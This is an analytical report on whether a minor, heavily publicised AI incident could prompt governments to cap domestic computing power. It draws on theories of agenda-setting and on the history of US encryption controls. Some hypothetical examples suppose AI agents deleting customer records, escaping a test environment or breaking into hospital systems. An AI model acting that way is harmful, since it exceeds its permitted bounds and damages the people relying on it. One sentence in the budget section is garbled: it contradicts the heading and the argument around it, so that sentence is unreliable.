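# Would minor AI incidents trigger sweeping controls on computing power?

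## What is being asked, and what would count as a yes?

Companies train and run advanced AI models in data centers that hold tens of thousands of specialized chips. Governments already control some of this hardware. The United States, for example, restricts sales of advanced chips to China. This report examines the prediction that a widely publicized AI accident that does little damage would lead a government to go much further and restrict the computing power available to its own AI developers. If the prediction is right, the rules for a very large industry could change within months of an event that hurt almost nobody.

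To judge the prediction against evidence, we first need to define "incident", "minor" and "sweeping". The definition of "sweeping" depends on some facts about chips.

### Incidents, harm and attention

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident in *Name it to tame it* as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of legally protected rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm an "AI hazard".

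Incident rules in nuclear power and aviation cover near misses as well as actual harm, as Ortega (2025) notes in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Ortega proposes that AI developers write a structured argument that a model poses no national security risk before they release it to the public. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would then count as an incident. For example, if a developer claims that its model cannot help a non-expert find and exploit software flaws, and somebody shows that it can, that would be an incident even though nobody was harmed. This wider definition suits a question about politics because a near miss can frighten people as much as an accident does. From here on, "AI incident" includes near misses that become public.

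In this report, an incident is minor if nobody dies and the damage is limited, however much attention it receives. Suppose a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software on its own) deletes a company's customer records, and the company restores them from a backup. That incident is minor even if it leads the evening news for a week. A medical AI error that kills one patient is more serious than that, even if only a trade journal reports it. Where it is unclear whether damage is limited, the OECD's dimensions of harm help: how many people or organizations the harm reaches, how far it spreads, and whether anyone can reverse it. The OECD also lists the potential to recur, which has little to do with how much damage the event did but is probably what alarms people about an accident that hurt nobody.

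Separating harm from attention also keeps the prediction testable. The prediction would be false almost by definition if "minor" meant "little noticed", and it could never come true if commentators decided afterwards that any event that led to a crackdown must have been major.

### Compute, and why regulators can reach it

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, distinguishes two meanings of "compute". The word can mean the hardware or the amount of calculation a task takes, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The paper compares this amount to the distance a car has traveled; a chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed.

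The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked figures of around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. If each chip performed 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about a third of its rated speed, the total was roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, have since used far more. The largest known run in the records of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Epoch researcher quoted by Transformer says a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 chips.

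Hardware on this scale is hard to hide and easy to withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with the other ingredients of AI. A published algorithm is very difficult to take back because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. A chip sits in one place, and whoever holds it can cut other users off. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Large clusters also need a lot of power and cooling, and buildings up to the size of several football fields.

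Sweeping controls on computing power are practicable because a single government could reach most of the world's AI hardware by regulating a handful of companies. Epoch AI estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of global compute since 2022 has landed in the United States, against about 10% in China.

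This reach has limits. A satellite image of a data center does not show which models run inside it. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, so hardware controls become much less effective once somebody steals or publishes the model.

### From reporting rules to caps

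A compute control is a rule that limits, licenses or monitors chips, data centers, cloud access or the size of training runs. Such rules form a rough ladder, from mild to severe:

1. Reporting above a training threshold: developers tell the government about any run over a set size. A US executive order of 2023 set the line at 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
2. Customer checks by cloud providers: companies that rent out computing power verify who their customers are, much as banks do. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such a scheme in 2023.
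3. Export licenses: sellers need permission to ship advanced chips to certain countries. US controls on sales to China are the obvious case, and the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed tighter ones in December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).
4. Location verification on chips: the exporter or owner must be able to show where a chip is. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require this through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip.
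5. Limits on data center building: authorities refuse or ration permits and grid connections. An example would be a moratorium on sites that draw more than 100 megawatts.
6. Caps on training runs: nobody may train a model above a set size. Sastry and colleagues describe one way to enforce a cap, which is to build chips with limited networking so that owners cannot join enough of them into one large cluster.

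A rule can set a training threshold in FLOP and still have little to do with hardware. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI notes. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using thresholds this way, to pick out models for closer scrutiny. If the duties that follow are evaluations and incident monitoring, the rule is mostly a model-level control, meaning a rule on testing, releasing or shutting down AI models that doesn't restrict hardware.

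A sweeping compute control is a binding one that restricts most advanced AI development in a country, domestic firms included. Reporting and customer checks fall short, since they inform the government and leave developers free to train what they like. Export licenses can hurt a foreign developer badly without restricting anyone at home. The same goes for location verification in its current form. The text of the Chip Security Act that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so a chip in Virginia would need no tracking. (A later law could extend the mechanism to domestic chips, and that would be cheaper once the technology existed.)

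That leaves building limits and caps, which are sweeping only under some conditions. If one county refuses a project, the developer takes it to the next county. A national moratorium on building would restrict everybody, but slowly, because existing data centers would keep running. If domestic developers needed a license for large runs, and a regulator could refuse it, the license would work much like a cap.

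How much a cap restricts depends on where it is set. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP, the old US reporting line, would not have restricted any of those models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models could well have used more, which is consistent with "most". Either way, a cap that sounds severe may restrict almost nobody on the day it passes. Without a new vote, the same cap could become more restrictive if training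 runs keep growing, or less restrictive if developers keep learning to get more from less compute.

### Four steps, each of which can fail

The prediction is a chain: the incident gets attention, the attention produces a rule, the rule targets hardware, and the rule is broad.

Headlines are weak evidence that an incident has drawn attention, because they are easy to produce and there are many of them. Better evidence would be that officials and the general public learned of the incident at about the same time, and that a legislature or agency then used some of its limited time to hold a hearing or formal inquiry on it. Political scientists call an event with this effect a focusing event. If coverage stays in the technology press, or fades before any official acts, the first step from incident to controls has not happened.

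The attention counts as having produced a rule only if the rule is binding, meaning a statute, a regulation or an executive order. Voluntary pledges do not count. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" and not cross each one until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, expressing interest and raising some objections. Even if every company adopted such limits, they would not meet the definition of a compute control, because they would be voluntary and based mainly on how well a model predicts text.

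Causation is harder to establish. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and by November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If an AI incident had filled the news in the week of the vote, many people would have credited it with a proposal that was already a year and a half old. An incident deserves credit only if it changed the text, won votes the bill lacked, or made the decision come much sooner. Debates, committee reports and earlier drafts can show whether it did. If no binding rule follows within about two years, it seems fair to say the step failed, though any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

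A rule's text will usually show whether it targets hardware, which means restricting or monitoring chips, data centers, cloud access or the size of training runs. Ortega's proposal is demanding but does none of this. Developers would have to notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate containment, investigate with extensive access to the model, and order every relevant developer to improve its security. If a legislature passed this after a minor incident, it would have responded forcefully, but the prediction would still have failed.

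Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the use of models cannot prevent the worst harms, because copies spread easily and are hard to find. They conclude that governments must also oversee development, where compute is the easiest input to track. But they would reserve compute controls for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs. A minor incident has, by definition, done little harm, so it supports compute controls only if people take it as a sign of something much worse to come. Whether they do will depend on the kind of incident.

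How broad a rule is depends on how much it changes what developers would otherwise have done. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading US companies were each using the equivalent of roughly 600,000 to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. A rule is broad if most of the leading developers have to cancel, shrink or ask permission for work they had planned. It is narrow if it applies only to exports or within one state, or if its cap on computing power is higher than anything they planned to train would need.

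If each of the chain's four steps had a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had happened, the whole chain would have about a 6% chance of succeeding. At 80% per step, the chance would be 41%. Those odds are for one incident, but there will be many. If fifty independent incidents each had a 1% chance of leading to sweeping controls, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. The incidents probably aren't independent, however, because whatever blocked a rule after one is likely to be there after the next, and the public may get used to such news. Incidents may also add up, so that the tenth leads to controls because of the other nine, and it would then be misleading to call any one of them the trigger.

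## How do political scientists explain sudden policy change after an event?

Most accidents don't change any laws, and laws sometimes change abruptly without an accident. Political scientists have two main theories to explain this. John Kingdon's 1984 theory describes how a problem, a proposal and a political opening come together. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's 1993 theory explains why a policy can barely change for decades and then change drastically within a year or two. Thomas Birkland, who studied disasters, worked out what sort of event gets a government's attention.

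### How a policy window opens and closes

Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model of how organizations make decisions, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces to a 1972 paper by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. They doubted that policymaking goes through orderly stages. In their model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for deciding often exist independently and combine unpredictably. A proposal can therefore be older than the problem it is eventually attached to, and they wrote of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

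Kingdon grouped the factors behind policy change into three streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials notice one when a statistic worsens, an existing program goes wrong, or something dramatic happens. The policy stream holds the proposals that specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups develop, often over many years. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organized interests. The streams mostly run on separate timetables. An accident can happen on any day, elections follow the calendar, and a workable draft law may take a decade.

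A policy window is a short period in which somebody can join the three streams. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call the people who join them policy entrepreneurs, who invest time, energy and resources in persuading others that their preferred solution fits the current problem. Kingdon, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, says they "lie in wait" with solutions at hand.

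The Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, summarizes Kingdon's account of policy windows. A window opens when a new problem appears or an old one is redefined, when the administration or parliament changes, or when the national mood shifts. It closes when the problem seems fixed, when people decide the effort is going nowhere, when the crisis passes or a key official leaves, or when no single remedy emerges. Problems exposed by minor incidents are especially likely to seem fixed. If the damage is limited, a company can often repair the fault and announce the repair within days, before a committee has met.

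Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that many windows of opportunity for policy change open, but most close before anyone can use them because attention shifts to another problem. There is rarely time to design a solution after the event, so one usually has to exist already.

Kingdon also had evidence that crises matter more in some fields than in others, based on how often the people he interviewed mentioned them. According to Mowl's summary in a student essay, transport policy was more sensitive to crises than health policy, partly because transport is ordinarily less visible to the public and its failures are more concentrated, as when a plane crash kills many people at once. Kingdon also found that powerful symbols and officials' own experiences mostly reinforced concerns that people already had. If that holds for AI, an incident will have the most effect on legislators who were already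 uneasy.

### Which events focus attention

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" fairly loosely. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, turned it into something researchers could look for. His definition, which he had also used in a book the year before, has five conditions:

1. The event is sudden. Officials and lobbyists have had no time to prepare for it. A slow decline in water quality fails this condition however much harm it does.
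2. It is relatively rare. Car crashes kill far more people than plane crashes, but they happen every day, so a single one seldom makes national news.
3. It does harm, or it reveals that greater harm is possible in the future.
4. The harm falls on a particular place or community of interest, which then has a reason to organize.
5. The public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time, so insiders cannot settle the matter quietly or agree on a story first.

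The "or" in the third condition allows a minor incident to qualify. An AI system that escapes a test environment and does no damage can still reveal a possibility that people had thought remote. Such an incident might fail other conditions, though. It isn't rare if similar ones occur every month. And if a developer investigates privately, briefs officials and publishes a report six weeks later, officials learn of the incident before the public does.

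In *After Disaster*, Birkland analyzed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured attention through news coverage and congressional hearings, and he looked at what witnesses discussed at those hearings. Hearings on earthquake relief and on building codes both count as attention to earthquakes, but only those on building codes are about preventing the next disaster.

Most of the events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field, but the four kinds led to quite different politics. An established community of seismologists and engineers used each new earthquake to argue for research and better preparation. No comparable group pressed for prevention after hurricanes, and discussion turned mainly to relief for the victims. Birkland recounts that after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, public anger at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year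 deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results because its effects were hard to see and the two sides were already entrenched.

Organized groups explain much of why some events change policy and others don't. After an event, some groups try to expand the issue and others try to contain it. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and does no lasting harm. A group that wants controls will describe this as a sign of what more capable systems will do everywhere. The developer will blame one faulty configuration, which it has since corrected. Both descriptions may be accurate. The committee's choice between them depends heavily on which side has experts to send, allies on the committee and a position it worked out earlier.

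However, Birkland's cases are weak evidence about minor incidents, because most are disasters that destroyed property, killed people or polluted a coastline. The natural disasters also recur in familiar forms. His findings support the idea that an event's features and the groups around it shape what happens next, but they don't show that an event with little damage could have had the same effect as the Exxon Valdez spill.

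### Why policy stays still and then jumps

Baumgartner and Jones borrowed the phrase "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that change little for long periods and then change fast. In politics, the long periods of stability usually depend on what they call a policy monopoly, a small set of institutions and interests that controls an issue. Its members share a favorable account of the issue, called the policy image. As long as that image stays favorable, outsiders have little reason to interfere, and insiders can respond to complaints with small adjustments.

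Baumgartner and Jones use pesticides in the United States as one of their cases. In the years after the Second World War, the Department of Agriculture and the farm committees in Congress handled the issue, and pesticides were usually portrayed as chemicals that raised harvests and wiped out pests. Critics replaced that image with one of poisoned wildlife and risks to human health, which gave other institutions a claim to decide policy. Environmental groups took their case to courts and other committees, and the new Environmental Protection Agency eventually took over the registration of pesticides. Baumgartner and Jones call this move between institutions venue shifting.

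Changes in image and venue then reinforce each other. A worse image attracts new participants, who take the issue to institutions less friendly to the old insiders. Their hearings produce bad publicity, which attracts more participants. Politicians who ignored the issue a year earlier now compete to lead on it. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014) describes the result as a "surge of self-reinforcing changes" that quickly produces a new equilibrium. An accident can start the process, but so can an election, a book or a court ruling.

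An AI data center can be seen as a source of growth, a military asset, a drain on the local power supply or a place where somebody is building something dangerous. Each image suggests a different venue, from a commerce committee to a county planning board. On this theory, a minor incident would matter if it changed the image enough for an institution that doesn't usually handle the issue to take it up.

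Baumgartner (2012) also argues that a single process may explain the whole range of policy change, from routine adjustments to upheavals. This view disagrees with scholars who sort policy change into distinct types with distinct causes. If it is right, researchers can look for evidence of that process in a large set of policy changes of every size. Budgets are the best source for such a set because governments record spending every year in comparable units.

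### The shape of budget changes

An older theory, incrementalism, held that officials take last year's policy and adjust it slightly. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, worked out what budgets should look like if that were true. If officials follow many indicators of what the country needs and adjust spending in proportion to all of them together, yearly budget changes should form a bell curve around the average. This is because the central limit theorem implies that the sum of many independent influences, none of them dominant, approaches a normal distribution, even if the separate influences are far from normal.

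Political scientists don't explain sudden policy change after an event. Jones and Baumgartner pooled the yearly percentage changes across categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. The typical program grew by about 4% a year. Changes clustered tightly around that figure, with few moderate departures from it and far more very large ones than a normal curve would produce. *Explaining Punctuations* finds the same pattern in data up to 2009. Researchers have found similar patterns in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

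Kurtosis measures this shape. It equals the mean fourth power of the changes' distances from their average, divided by the square of the variance. The variance is the mean of the squared distances. Using fourth powers gives great weight to rare, extreme changes. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3. By comparison, if 98 out of 100 budget changes are zero, one is a rise of 10% and one is a cut of 10%, the average is zero, the variance is 2 and the mean fourth power is 200. The kurtosis is then 200 divided by 2 squared, or 50.

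In *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) calculated the figure for a range of American institutions. They expected it to rise with friction, meaning the burdens and veto points that an institution puts between a signal and a decision.

| Changes in | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Federal budget authority, 1947–2000 | 85.3 |
| Federal outlays, 1800–1994 | 59.6 |
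| House hearings | 29.3 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 |
| Statutes | 23.8 |
| New York Times stories on politics | 10.2 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 |
| Dow Jones index, daily | 7.6 |
| House election results | 3.7 |
| Normal curve, for comparison | 3.0 |

The broad ranking fits what Jones and colleagues expected. Budgets, which combine the difficulty of passing a law with entrenched routines, have much higher kurtosis than elections and stock prices. But statutes score lower than hearings, even though passing a law is much harder than holding a hearing. Jones and colleagues concede that kurtosis is too sensitive to extreme values, which is why they left out changes of more than 1,000%. When they estimated the length of the tails directly, statutes were more punctuated than hearings, with executive orders in between, as they had predicted.

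Executive orders matter here because a president can issue one without Congress. If their lower score reflects lower friction, a small incident is more likely to produce an order than a statute. The next president can revoke an order just as easily, and this happened to the 2023 reporting threshold for large training runs. Jones and colleagues also found that governments enter new fields in a rush and withdraw from old ones more gradually. Sweeping controls on domestic computing power would be a new field for any government, so they would probably come, if at all, as one of the large jumps.

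### How a small event can release a large response

Jones and Baumgartner give two reasons why responses are out of proportion to events. One is that people focus their attention on a few indicators and neglect the rest until something forces them to look. For example, policymakers had plenty of information that pointed to problems at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, but they treated it as irrelevant until photographs of prisoner abuse there appeared in 2004. In a simulation, Jones and Baumgartner combined five indicators with equal weights and got a kurtosis of 2.94, close to the 3 of a normal distribution. When they gave one indicator 80% of the weight, the kurtosis rose to 5.65.

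The other reason is friction, which can produce sudden change even without an accident, as it did with Social Security, the US public pension program. In 1940 the program covered only 6% of the elderly. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman asked for an expansion, advisory commissions supported one, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone, but Congress made only two very minor adjustments between 1939 and 1950. Then in 1950 it raised benefits by 77% and greatly extended coverage, and spending grew by 25% the next fiscal year and 37% the year after. Jones and colleagues compare this to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates together while pressure builds, until they slip and make up for years of missed movement.

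Suppose, for example, that a legislature acts only when unanswered pressure reaches 4, and that each AI incident adds 1. The legislature does nothing after the first three incidents. The fourth brings the total to 4, and the legislature responds to all of it at once, so an event of size 1 produces a response of size 4.

The legislature's response matches the pressure that built up over the whole period, although it looks four times too large when compared with the last incident alone. The fourth incident determined when the law passed but added only a quarter of the pressure. The rest came from the three earlier incidents, which had seemed to fail. A small event can therefore trigger a large change without being its main cause. Severity is also a poor guide to consequences, because an incident of size 3 leads to no new law if no pressure has built up, while an incident of size 1 is enough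 if pressure has already reached 3.

Jones and Baumgartner's own simulation has three features that this example leaves out, and each of them changes the result:

- Pressure can blow over. Their signals can be negative as well as positive. If good news worth 2 arrives after the third incident, the store falls from 3 to 1, and the legislature needs three more incidents before it acts.
- Institutions can respond in part. If the legislature answers half of each incident straight away and carries the other half forward, it makes six small responses of 0.5. The large one comes only with the seventh incident. Modest measures such as reporting rules could postpone a crackdown in this way.
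- The response can be amplified. With a multiplier of 1.5, four units of pressure bring a response of 6, which is more than the incidents warranted even when taken together.

Jones and Baumgartner ran the simulation for a million periods with signals drawn from a normal curve. Whenever friction was appreciable, the responses had a tall peak and fat tails. Real budgets had an even sharper peak and fatter tails than a simulation with strong friction. They conclude that friction cannot fully explain budgets, almost certainly because the simulation left out bandwagons and the limits of attention. For AI, stored pressure may therefore be only part of what turns a small incident into a large rule. Legislators copying one another could also contribute.

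Sudden policy change is hard to forecast because polls, bills and earlier hearings give only some idea of how much pressure has built up, and nothing measures how much more a particular legislature will ignore before it acts.

### Do these theories explain only in hindsight?

A historian who looks backwards from a new law will nearly always find an event that seems to have caused it, because accidents and scandals happen every week and some are bound to precede any vote. If researchers call an event "focusing" only after policy has changed, the claim that focusing events change policy is true by definition. This is the most damaging objection to the approach, and it applies with some force to AI, where commentators announce a turning point every few months.

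Birkland's definition is a partial answer. He speaks of "potential" focusing events and identifies them by features of the event itself, so a researcher can test the theory by listing every qualifying earthquake and counting how many changed the agenda. Researchers still have to use judgment, because "rare" and "potentially greater harm" have no fixed thresholds. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later overview of the field, accepts that focusing events "operate differently at different times and in different policy domains". This is a reasonable reply to the cases where the agenda did not change, but it makes the theory less useful for a new domain with a short record.

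Kingdon's framework has a similar weakness. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the main works on it, but only 334 that applied it. They cite an earlier review's complaint that researchers use Kingdon's terms but define them differently. If a "window" can be any moment when policy changed, the framework fits every case. Its defenders have since agreed on common hypotheses and begun to test them in more countries, which should make it easier to see when the framework fails. They have also tried to extend it from agenda-setting, its original subject, to the decisions that follow.

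Defenders of punctuated equilibrium do not try to predict single events. Jones and colleagues note that geologists cannot forecast a particular earthquake, although earthquakes follow a regular statistical pattern. Similarly, the theory predicts that large policy changes will occur more often than a normal curve would suggest, but not when or on which issue.

Even that more modest claim has critics. Fat tails in policy need not come from friction, because the world may be more turbulent in some years than in others. *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes*, a summary on the site PoliSciData, describes a study that found the spread of inputs such as public opinion does vary over time. This variation can have a large effect. A government with no friction would respond to every signal in exact proportion. If the signals followed a normal curve in nine years out of ten and one five times as wide in the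 tenth, its pooled responses would have a kurtosis of about 16.

The two explanations can produce much the same curve, but they imply different responses to a minor AI incident. Such an incident can occasionally bring a sweeping rule if large jumps in policy mostly reflect friction, but it should bring only a minor rule if they mostly reflect large shocks in the world.

Some evidence for friction is hard to explain by turbulent years. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compared several stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and found more friction at later stages in each country. The same wars and recessions affect a country's parliament and its budget office in roughly the same years, so differences between the stages probably come from the institutions. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of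 Punctuated Equilibrium* concluded that the fat tails themselves were highly robust. Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, found that Brazil's budgets became modestly less punctuated after the transition to democracy. They suggest that democracies take in more information and so adjust sooner.

Scholars still disagree about how to measure patterns of policy change. Many now use L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis on which a normal curve scores 0.123. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a debate over whether it fits the theory, since some scholars hold that stability and sudden change are separate features that one number cannot represent. Breunig, Koski and Mortensen (2010) found large differences between categories of spending in Denmark and the United States, which the overall pattern conceals. A high average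 for government as a whole is therefore weak evidence of how AI policy in particular will change.

It is easier to predict that an event will get attention than that it will produce a law. A sudden, frightening event with clear victims will usually get coverage and often a hearing. But an American statute needs majorities in both houses and the president's signature, and opponents can use each step to stop it. Social Security received years of attention before Congress passed a law. Forecasters can be fairly confident that a certain kind of AI incident will lead to hearings, but they should be much less confident that it will lead to a binding rule within two years.

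Neither theory settles which remedy wins, though Kingdon expects it to be a proposal that was already prepared. In the friction example, the legislature responds with a force of 4, but the model doesn't specify whether that means fines, safety tests or a cap on training runs. The law that followed the Exxon Valdez made shippers liable for the cost of spills and required safer tankers, but did not limit how much oil they could carry. Congress had been arguing over liability for years, so it had a liability bill ready when the public demanded action. Among controls on AI hardware, chip tracking for exports has a drafted bill and sponsors in Congress. A cap on domestic training runs would need both before a short window could help it much.

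## Did incidents bring broad controls on encryption?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks, phone makers, spies and criminals all depend on it, so governments have argued for decades about how far to restrict it. The broadest American controls came before any public incident involving encryption, and no later attack brought them back, including the September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Australia and Britain did obtain strong powers over encrypted services, but an incident clearly contributed only in Australia, where it sped up a bill already before parliament.

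### Export rules without an incident

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies treated encryption as a munition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. A company needed a State Department license to sell encryption products abroad, under the same laws that covered rocket launchers. No statute limited what encryption people could use within the United States.

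The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) gives two official reasons for these rules, neither of which depended on a particular event. Intelligence officials expected encryption to eventually reduce their ability to intercept foreign messages, and they wanted to delay this. Licensing also let the government see what companies were developing and try to influence the designs.

In practice, the rules kept the keys in exported programs weak. A key is a number, and an eavesdropper with a fast enough computer can find it by trying every possibility. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, companies could easily export mass-market programs only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion such keys, and a computer that tests a million per second could try them all in 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would need about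 2,300 years for the 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted for its own unclassified data. To check that each program used the approved method, the State Department sent the company some data and a random key and compared the results. Products built only for banking could use keys of any length.

These were export rules, but they also affected Americans. Software companies complained that it was impractical to develop separate products for the domestic and foreign markets. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, write that many companies exported weakened versions or stayed out of foreign markets. Export controls on AI chips probably affect Americans less, since Nvidia has sold less powerful chips in China while selling its best ones in the United States.

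The government loosened the rules in small steps from 1983. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department and gave the Justice Department a say in export decisions. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add, within two years, a way for the authorities to recover keys. The administration dropped that condition in 1998. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of encryption of any strength to individuals, companies and other non-government users. Most products still needed a technical review first, and the government kept its restrictions on seven countries that it considered sponsors of terrorism.

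Trade concerns were a major reason for this. By the mid-1990s, experts were projecting billions of dollars in lost sales, and foreign companies already offered strong encryption. A May 1999 ruling also contributed. In it, a federal appeals court struck down the Commerce Department's rules as a prior restraint on speech, because programmers use source code to express ideas. Other courts, however, had upheld similar rules.

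In Congress, the outcome depended on which committee had the bill. In 1999, the House committees on the judiciary, commerce and international relations all approved a bill to free encryption exports, while the armed services and intelligence committees approved much more restrictive versions of it. Baumgartner and Jones describe this effect of policy venue. If an AI incident led to a bill on computing power, the bill's content might depend as much on the committee as on the incident.

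### The Clipper chip

The closest precedent for a control built into AI chips is the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. It was a response to a device AT&T had announced in 1992, which plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. In a briefing for the National Security Council, FBI director Sessions (1993) noted that the device was easy to use and cost about $1,000, half the price of comparable equipment. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, though hardly anyone could have done so yet.

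The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, developed a replacement chip with a stronger cipher and a way for the police to decrypt communications. AT&T agreed to use it and recalled the original devices. In return, the government would buy a large number of the new ones. The FBI planned to order 9,000 for $9 million, preferably using a fund of assets seized from criminals. Other manufacturers did not have to use the chip, but those that did could export strong encryption, which the rules otherwise made very difficult.

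The method was called key escrow, because the government held a spare key to every chip. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how it worked:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key. Two agencies each held one part of a copy of that key, and neither part was any use alone.
2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a temporary session key and used it to encrypt the conversation.
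3. The chip also sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field". This contained the serial number (32 bits), the session key in encrypted form (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short value for detecting errors or tampering. A key common to all Clipper chips encrypted the whole field.
4. Police with a wiretap order decrypted the field with the common key and read the serial number. They then asked the two agencies for their parts of the chip's secret key, which together unlocked the session key and so the conversation.

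This gave the police access only if callers couldn't send a false field. The receiving chip therefore decrypted nothing until it had received a valid one. But it didn't have the other chip's secret key, so it could test only the checksum. Because the checksum was just 16 bits long, about one random field in 65,536 would pass.

In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, experimented with an encryption card that the NSA had given him and found that a modified device could try random access fields until one passed. Its user would then have the government's strong cipher, but the police would find nothing useful in the access field.

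The New York Times put the story at the top of its front page. NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, replied that June, insisting that key escrow had met its basic design objective and was voluntary. The discovery harmed nobody and drew a great deal of attention, so it resembles the minor AI incidents in the prediction, but it made a control on chips less likely. If somebody publicly defeated a tracking feature on AI chips, the effect might be similar.

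Kehl and colleagues call the flaw the "final death blow" to Clipper, but Blaze thinks key escrow would probably have failed anyway. A database of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target for thieves. Clipper also required special hardware when software could encrypt data at almost no extra cost, and only AT&T ever made a full product with it. Blaze's explanation seems better, because the government kept proposing other forms of key escrow for several years after 1994, and those failed too.

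One of those later efforts would have been compulsory. In 1997, at the FBI director's urging, a House committee approved a ban on making, distributing or importing any encryption product without a back door for the government, according to Zeus News' *Congress Mulls Stiff Crypto Laws*. This sweeping control won committee approval without a major incident, but the full House never voted on it.

### What happened after attacks

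Four later cases show what governments did when they wanted access again. The first three involved far too many deaths to be minor incidents as this report defines them.

| Event | Proposal | Time between | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001: nearly 3,000 deaths | Ban on encryption without a back door | 2 days | Sponsor gave up after five weeks |
| San Bernardino shooting, December 2015: 14 deaths | Court order against Apple, then the Burr-Feinstein draft | 11 weeks for the order, 19 for the draft | FBI dropped the case; nobody introduced the draft as a bill |
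| Melbourne stabbing, November 2018: 1 victim killed | Assistance and Access Bill | Bill came 7 weeks before the attack | Parliament passed it 4 weeks after the attack |
| No known event | British order to Apple, reportedly January 2025 | None | Apple withdrew a security feature in Britain; courts have yet to rule on legality |

Four cases are too few to support a statistical claim, but the severity of an attack did not decide whether an encryption law followed. The worst attack led to no such law, and the Australian law followed an attack that killed one person.

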